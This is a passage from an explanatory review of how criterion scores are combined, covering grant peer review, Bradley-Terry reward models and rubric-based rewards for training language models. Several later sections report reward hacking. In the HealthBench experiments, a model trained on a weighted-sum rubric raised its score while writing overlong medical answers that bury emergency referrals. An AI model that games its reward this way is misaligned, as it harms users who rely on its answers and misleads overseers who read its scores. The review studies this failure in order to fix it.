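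Among reviewers who changed their overall score after the panel discussion, only 43% also changed a criterion score. An analyst who used the final scores could mistake an out-of-date criterion score for an unusual weighting. Erosheva and colleagues used the preliminary scores to study how reviewers weighted the criteria.

Heesen (2022), in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, doubts that better procedures can entirely remove commensuration bias. Heesen uses social choice theory, which is also used to study the doctrinal paradox, to argue that grant reviewers often cannot avoid this bias. A reviewer would show an especially clear form of it by scoring a woman's proposal higher than a man's on every criterion but preferring the man's overall. Heesen notes that Erosheva and colleagues looked for a similar bias against Black applicants and found mostly null results.

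### Whether disagreement predicts success

Lee argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* that experts can legitimately differ over how to interpret and apply the same criteria. If bold projects divide reviewers in this way, a funder might find unusually valuable work by looking for applications whose scores vary widely.

Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) tested this idea in *Do Funding Applications Where Peer Reviewers Disagree Have Higher Citations?* They studied 227 funded applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed, and counted citations to the resulting papers, adjusted for field and year. Applications with better average scores led to more citations. Disagreement between reviewers, measured by the standard deviation and the range of their scores, was not associated with citations.

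The finding gives funders no reason to prefer divisive applications, but it doesn't settle whether they should. The sample didn't include divisive applications that went unfunded, so nobody could count what they would have produced. Citations are also an imperfect measure of a bold idea's value. As with answers (b) and (c) earlier, the standard deviation cannot show whether reviewers disagreed about a proposal's merits or about how to weigh the criteria.

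Even the link between average scores and later success varies between studies. In *NIH Grant Reviews Don't Predict Success*, Grens describes an analysis of funded NIH projects in which reviewers' scores did not predict later publications and citations. That analysis did not examine disagreement among reviewers. A better test of whether disagreement is informative would use each reviewer's criterion scores to separate disputes about how to weigh the criteria from disputes about facts, then follow both funded and rejected projects. A funder could make part of this possible by selecting some borderline applications for funding at random and tracking what all the applicants did afterwards.

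## Training models on preferences or on rubrics

A conference chair can read the reasons behind a puzzling rating, but a model in training receives only the number, and training adjusts the model to raise it. If the rule for combining criteria lets a poor response score high, training can make such responses more common.

Developers mostly get this number either by training a reward model on preference pairs or by having an LLM judge check each answer against a rubric.

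### From votes to rewards

A reward is the natural logarithm of an answer's strength in the Bradley-Terry model, so the model's rule for predicting votes becomes:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a reward. Training adjusts it to reduce the loss, which for each vote is:

loss = −ln(predicted probability of the rater's actual choice)

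Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B.

| Reward of A minus reward of B | Predicted votes for A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.673 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.713 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.927 |

The loss is lowest when the predicted share matches the real one, at a gap of ln(60/40) = ln(1.5) = 0.41.

The same gap appears whether 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or everyone wavers and picks A 60% of the time. The training loss depends only on the vote totals, so collecting more votes of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues' ordinary reward models were so poor at detecting divided pairs.

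Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent public from an evenly split one, but two per rater can, under mild conditions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter result, that raters must rank three or more answers before groups with different preferences can be identified. The two results rest on different assumptions, but both require a dataset that records which judgments came from the same person.

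The next stage of training can magnify a small reward gap. Developers usually reward the model for high-scoring answers and penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(β × reward gap), where β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original behaviour. If the original model gave A and B equally often, a gap of 0.41 makes it give A 60% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 5 and 98% with β = 10. Training on the preferences of a public split 60 to 40 can therefore produce a model that almost always gives the majority's answer.

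Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers also take a majority vote before training the reward model. A 60–40 split in favor of response A then looks the same as a unanimous vote for it.

### Slight and strong preferences

Votes also leave out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose each person assigns each answer a value from 0 to 1 and always votes for the one they value more.

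| Raters | Value of A | Value of B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | B |
| Everyone, on average | 0.36 | 0.70 | A wins, 60 to 40 |

The reward model gives A the higher reward, although B has almost twice the average value. This result depends on people voting firmly. If they instead wavered as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, with these values as rewards, the first group would pick A only 52% of the time and the second would pick B 73% of the time, so B would win with 58% of the votes. Wavering therefore gives some information about how strong preferences are, but Halpern and colleagues explain that it is still impossible to reliably tell from votes which answer has the higher average value, even when there are only two answers.

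*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

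Maximising average value may not always be the right goal for developers. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who wants to weigh strength of preference has to ask people how strong their preferences are.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of votes against the other answers. The result holds when votes are unlimited, every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and the model can give each answer any reward.

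If an answer's average predicted share of votes were below its real share, raising its reward would reduce the loss, so the two shares must be equal for every answer when the loss is at its lowest. A higher reward always means a higher predicted share, so ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by their real average shares. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, so the 2023 paper's contribution was to apply it to hidden differences among raters.

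The Borda count can reverse a majority's preference. Suppose three of five raters prefer answer A to answer B. A developer then adds C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Three raters now rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

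B now gets the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A versus B. A's supporters could reverse this by pretending to prefer C to B. B's average would drop to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives raters this incentive to misreport their preferences.

Near-copies such as C are common because language models often phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but somebody has to decide which answers count as similar. The Borda count also favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate. That may be a fair compromise on a contested political question, but critics object that the rule favours bland answers.

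Real reward models have a further problem because they calculate every reward from the same limited set of features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank B above A even if every rater prefers A, though the proof doesn't show how often this happens. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites later work showing that suitable weights in the loss can prevent it.

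Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use rewards. It looks for a mixture of answers that would get at least half the votes against any other mixture. This helps when majority preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. But if 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the best mixture is A every time, so the minority's preference has no effect. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes instead that a model's behaviour reflect the proportions of different preferences in the population.

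### Preferences about different criteria

The same loss of information occurs when raters judge by different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset where raters chose the more helpful answer in half the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful answer a higher reward than a safe one, and how often it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

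| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, trained on both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, using its low estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model often let an answer's helpfulness make up for its harm. Like Zhang and colleagues' later models, the distributional model predicts a range of rewards for each answer. On its own it did worse than the ordinary combined model, but it did better when the researchers ranked answers by a reward near the bottom of the predicted range, which is low for an answer that is helpful but harmful. This method is useful when nobody recorded which question each rater answered. If the dataset includes that information, keeping the criteria apart is simpler.

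Several developers did so in 2023. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for its Llama 2 chatbots, and used the safety reward when a prompt was risky or an answer scored badly for safety. Safe RLHF, a method from Peking University, maximised helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a limit. Wu and colleagues had raters mark particular passages as irrelevant, false or incomplete, and trained a reward model for each kind of fault. These methods used the same few criteria for every prompt.

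### Turning a rubric into a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write a separate rubric for each question. It read the question and a reference answer, then listed 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely.

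The researchers tried two ways to produce the reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. One example question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the essential one about recommending a safe dose would get 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

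In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. This is a holistic rating, but the judge can see the criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues compared these methods with a judge that gave one score without a rubric. Implicit aggregation did up to 31% better, in relative terms, on a test of medical conversations and 7% better on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Explicit aggregation also improved on the original model, but implicit aggregation did best overall. The researchers describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle.

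A separate medical experiment shows where the gains came from.

| Basis for the judge's single score | Medical test score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone or a rubric alone added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge better information about what the answer should contain. GPT-4o-mini judged both the training answers and the medical test, so that test could have favoured models that had learned to exploit the judge's quirks, a problem the multiple-choice test avoids.

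None of these baselines was a reward model trained on preference pairs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, cites a more direct comparison. A judge using a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of judging, but using it as the reward in training produced better models. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers therefore does not fully predict how well a reward will work in training.

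Developers can also extract a rubric from preference pairs. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to suggest criteria that might explain each preference, check whether a judge using them picked the preferred answer, and revise them if it did not. With criteria from 70 pairs, the model Qwen3-8B judged 80.9% of a test correctly, compared with 78.2% for a reward model trained on 26 million pairs. Qwen3-8B already scored about 74% without the rubric, so the 70 pairs alone do not explain its result. A person can read and correct the criteria, unlike the internal weights of a reward model.

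Rubric rewards take a lot of computation. With 16 answers per question and an average of 7.5 criteria, explicit aggregation needs 120 verdicts per question. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation by training a simple classifier to read verdicts from the internal activity of a small model. Training on this judge's rewards produced a better science model than training on those of a larger judge that wrote out its verdicts and took 10.7 times as long.

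### HealthBench and the cost of adding up

The medical test in these experiments was HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by doctors, or roughly ten per conversation. An LLM judge checks each answer against the criteria for its conversation, some of which subtract points. HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

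*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses both sets to test what happens when a model trains on a weighted sum. It calls the score on the conversation-specific criteria "coverage", because such rubrics mostly list things an answer should include, and the score on the consensus criteria "appropriateness". The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics from RubricHub three times, with different random seeds. None of the consensus criteria appeared in the training rubrics.

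Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at the usual HealthBench score would have seen an improvement. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early; in a repeat of the training, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the conversation, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as a correct decision about whether the child needs urgent care, and the reminder is much easier to produce.

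The researchers then changed one thing at a time. The table shows averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counting triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be met in full | 33.8 | 34.9 |
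| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the paper's own method | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights barely helped. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model raised appropriateness to 49.3 but stopped most of the learning. Changing how the judge combined the criteria, without rewording them, helped more. The conjunctive groups recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and a single score for the whole list recovered 38%.

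Under the conjunctive rule, a model gains much more from completing a group of criteria than from meeting isolated ones. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria. In a weighted sum, meeting one of them always adds a third of the group's weight to the score. In a conjunctive group, it adds nothing unless the answer also meets the other two. If the model meets each of those two 20% of the time, independently, the expected gain from meeting the first is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4% of the group's weight. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the expected gain is 81%.

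The single-score result matters most for choosing between holistic and analytic ratings. Separate verdicts contain more information than one score, but the weighted sum used that information badly. A judge reading the whole list could decide that a buried emergency referral spoiled the answer, while the sum counted it as one missed item among many. A holistic verdict can therefore lose less information than a bad sum. But the judge still had the rubric, so the result doesn't support unguided overall scores, which did worst among the judge-based rewards in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment. A developer can use the single score as the reward and keep the separate verdicts for diagnosis.

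### A bad sum or a missing criterion?

An earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), explains the same kind of failure differently. LLM judges with a rubric preferred a trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, judges from the same group of models preferred the original's answers on 78.4%. The paper concludes that the rubrics omitted important faults, so even an accurate judge would reward the wrong answers.

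*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports both explanations. It added one criterion to every rubric: whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the user. With the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the criteria did. With a single score for the whole list, appropriateness rose from 36.7 to 44.1. The two changes together helped more than either alone, but the model still scored ten points below its untrained version. The new criterion closely resembles what the consensus criteria test, so some of the improvement was to be expected.

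Judging errors can also grow during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers had not met rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make any fixed weakness harder to exploit by leaving out some criteria at random at each training step. All the answers to a question are scored with the same shortened rubric, so their rewards remain comparable.

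#### What ProRubric does and does not fix

ProRubric adds the cancelling conditions described earlier. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where to send the patient, then rewrites each group as a paragraph. Across seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, a model with 4 billion parameters trained this way averaged 46.9, compared with 45.6 for one trained on the weighted sum. With 8 billion parameters, the averages were 52.2 and 50.4.

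The model trained with ProRubric still gave medical answers that were less appropriate than the untrained model's and more than three times as long. ProRubric still sums the groups' scores, so extra material can still raise the total. The results also don't show that a group should earn credit only when all its criteria are met, because giving partial credit within each group worked about as well (36.3). In medicine, ProRubric was no better than asking for one score for the whole list. Its clearest advantage was in science, where it recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

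Ordinary fine-tuning did better than training with any of the rewards in the medical table. After being trained to imitate answers that RubricHub had selected as the best of six, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.1 for coverage and 66.3 for appropriateness. The same rubrics can therefore help in choosing among a few answers but do harm as a target for long optimisation. However, fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points.

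The size of the collapse also depends on the judge. It was only eight points when the judge came from the same family as the one used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored appropriateness, agreed with doctors nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale up to 1). Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers to the weighted-sum model's in 66% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred them in 94%. These two judges disagreed about whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's. No doctors compared the trained models' answers.

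On a broader measure of appropriateness, combining the criteria into a weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers do not know why writing improved.

### Limiting extreme scores

Fan and colleagues found in November 2026 that a better way of adding up criterion scores can also improve training. In their experiments, the judge's score for each criterion is the log-odds of "yes" over "no", so one very confident verdict can outweigh several ordinary ones. An answer that meets one of three criteria can therefore outscore an answer that meets two, if the judge is confident enough about the one.

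| Answer | Original scores | Sum | Clipped scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4, 4, −3 | 5 | 4, 4, −2 | 6 |
| Y | −2, −2, 14 | 10 | −2, −2, 4 | 0 |

The method sorts all the scores for a question into a low cluster and a high cluster and finds the median of each, here −2 and 4. It then moves any score outside that range to the nearer median. The score of 14 becomes 4, and X overtakes Y.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with different versions of the reward. The original model scored 43.3 on WritingBench, a test scored by a separate model. Training raised the score to 45.8 with the unclipped sum, 48.5 with scores converted to probabilities, and 52.2 with clipping. Each trained score is an average of three runs, and the differences between methods were much larger than those between runs.

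The ranking tests described earlier count how many criteria each answer meets, so they are a poor guide to whether some criteria should count more. The benchmark's official importance weights lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten settings, but rankings that reflect importance should sometimes differ from a simple count. Clipping makes the sum a closer match to the number of criteria met, but an answer can still make up for a missed emergency referral by meeting easy criteria. In training, Fan and colleagues tested clipping only on writing, the one domain where *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a plain weighted sum made answers more appropriate.
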